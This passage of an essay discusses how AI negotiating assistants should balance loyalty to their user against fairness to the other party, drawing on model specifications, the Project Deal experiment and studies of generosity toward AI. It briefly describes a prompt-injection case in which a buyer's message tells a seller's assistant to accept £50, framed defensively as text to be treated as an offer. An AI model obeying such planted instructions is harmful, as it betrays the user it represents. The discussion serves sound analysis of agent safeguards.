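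OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can change. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company says it gives priority to user and developer control within set limits. Its aims include preventing serious harm to users "or others". A high price for a bicycle would hardly count as serious harm, so this aim allows a wide range of prices.

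Both companies also warn that outsiders may try to manipulate an assistant. OpenAI gives the example of malicious instructions hidden in a website, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in an email as information rather than commands. So if a buyer's message tells the seller's assistant to accept £50, the assistant should treat that as an offer.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public rules make AI fairer, because people need to understand how an AI is treating them before they can object. These rules give only limited help to a buyer dealing with a seller's AI, because she may not know which company's model it is and can't see the seller's instructions.

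### Loyalty, a floor or the user's own generosity

The case for loyal representation is that a principal needs somebody on her side. A solicitor who secretly gave weight to the other party's finances would be hard to trust, and the other party can hire a solicitor too. Honesty still protects the buyer from fraud, and the buyer can always refuse the deal. The American ratings also give this view some support, if Niszczota and Antoniou are right that people dislike a model being too generous with its principal's money.

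The weak point in the case for loyal agents is the assumption that both sides are represented equally well. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus. Loyalty on both sides doesn't correct this imbalance and may widen it, because the stronger agent serves its principal better.

A fairness floor would guarantee the other party a minimum, whatever the principal wanted. If each side of the bicycle sale had to get at least a quarter of the total gain, the price would have to be between $40 and $60, which rules out both $38 and $65. The floor would protect people who don't realise they are getting a bad deal.

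But the assistant would need to know how much each side gains. If the buyer pretended her limit was $50, the gain would appear to be $20 instead of $40, and the highest price the assistant could charge would fall from $60 to $45. A floor based on public information, such as recent prices for similar bicycles, would be harder to manipulate but would ignore how much the sale is worth to these two people.

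Users might also avoid an assistant with a floor. Niszczota and Antoniou cite research on driverless cars in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but did not want to own one. Similarly, people might want other people's assistants, but not their own, to settle for less money than they could get. A developer that introduced a floor could lose customers to one that didn't, so a marketplace or a regulator would be better placed to impose it.

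An assistant could instead be as generous as its user would be, since the money is hers and some people don't want the best price. One Project Deal participant asked for friendly bargaining because the buyers were colleagues and he didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. A perfectly loyal assistant should respect that wish, so copying a user's generosity conflicts with loyalty only if loyalty means getting as much money as possible.

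People's generosity is hard to copy when it depends on who receives it. The Osaka participants offered 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to an AI, so an assistant that learned from its user's dealings with chatbots would be too stingy with people. Even an assistant that copied its user exactly could make her look worse than if she had given the money herself, because the British raters judged a gift of £3 out of £10 less appropriate from a model than from a person, by 0.18 points on their scale.

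Instructions about how to bargain may not help much either. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction. A user who wants her assistant to be generous may therefore need to give it a lower asking price rather than ask it to be nice.

The case for a floor is strongest when the other party can't refuse. The British raters marked models down for low offers in the dictator game, but the Americans saw no extra reason to refuse a model's low offer in the ultimatum game. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers only weakly suggest that people want more protection for those who can't refuse. Providing that protection would mean treating a bicycle buyer, who can go elsewhere, differently from a flatmate whose share of the rent someone else's assistant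 has already decided.
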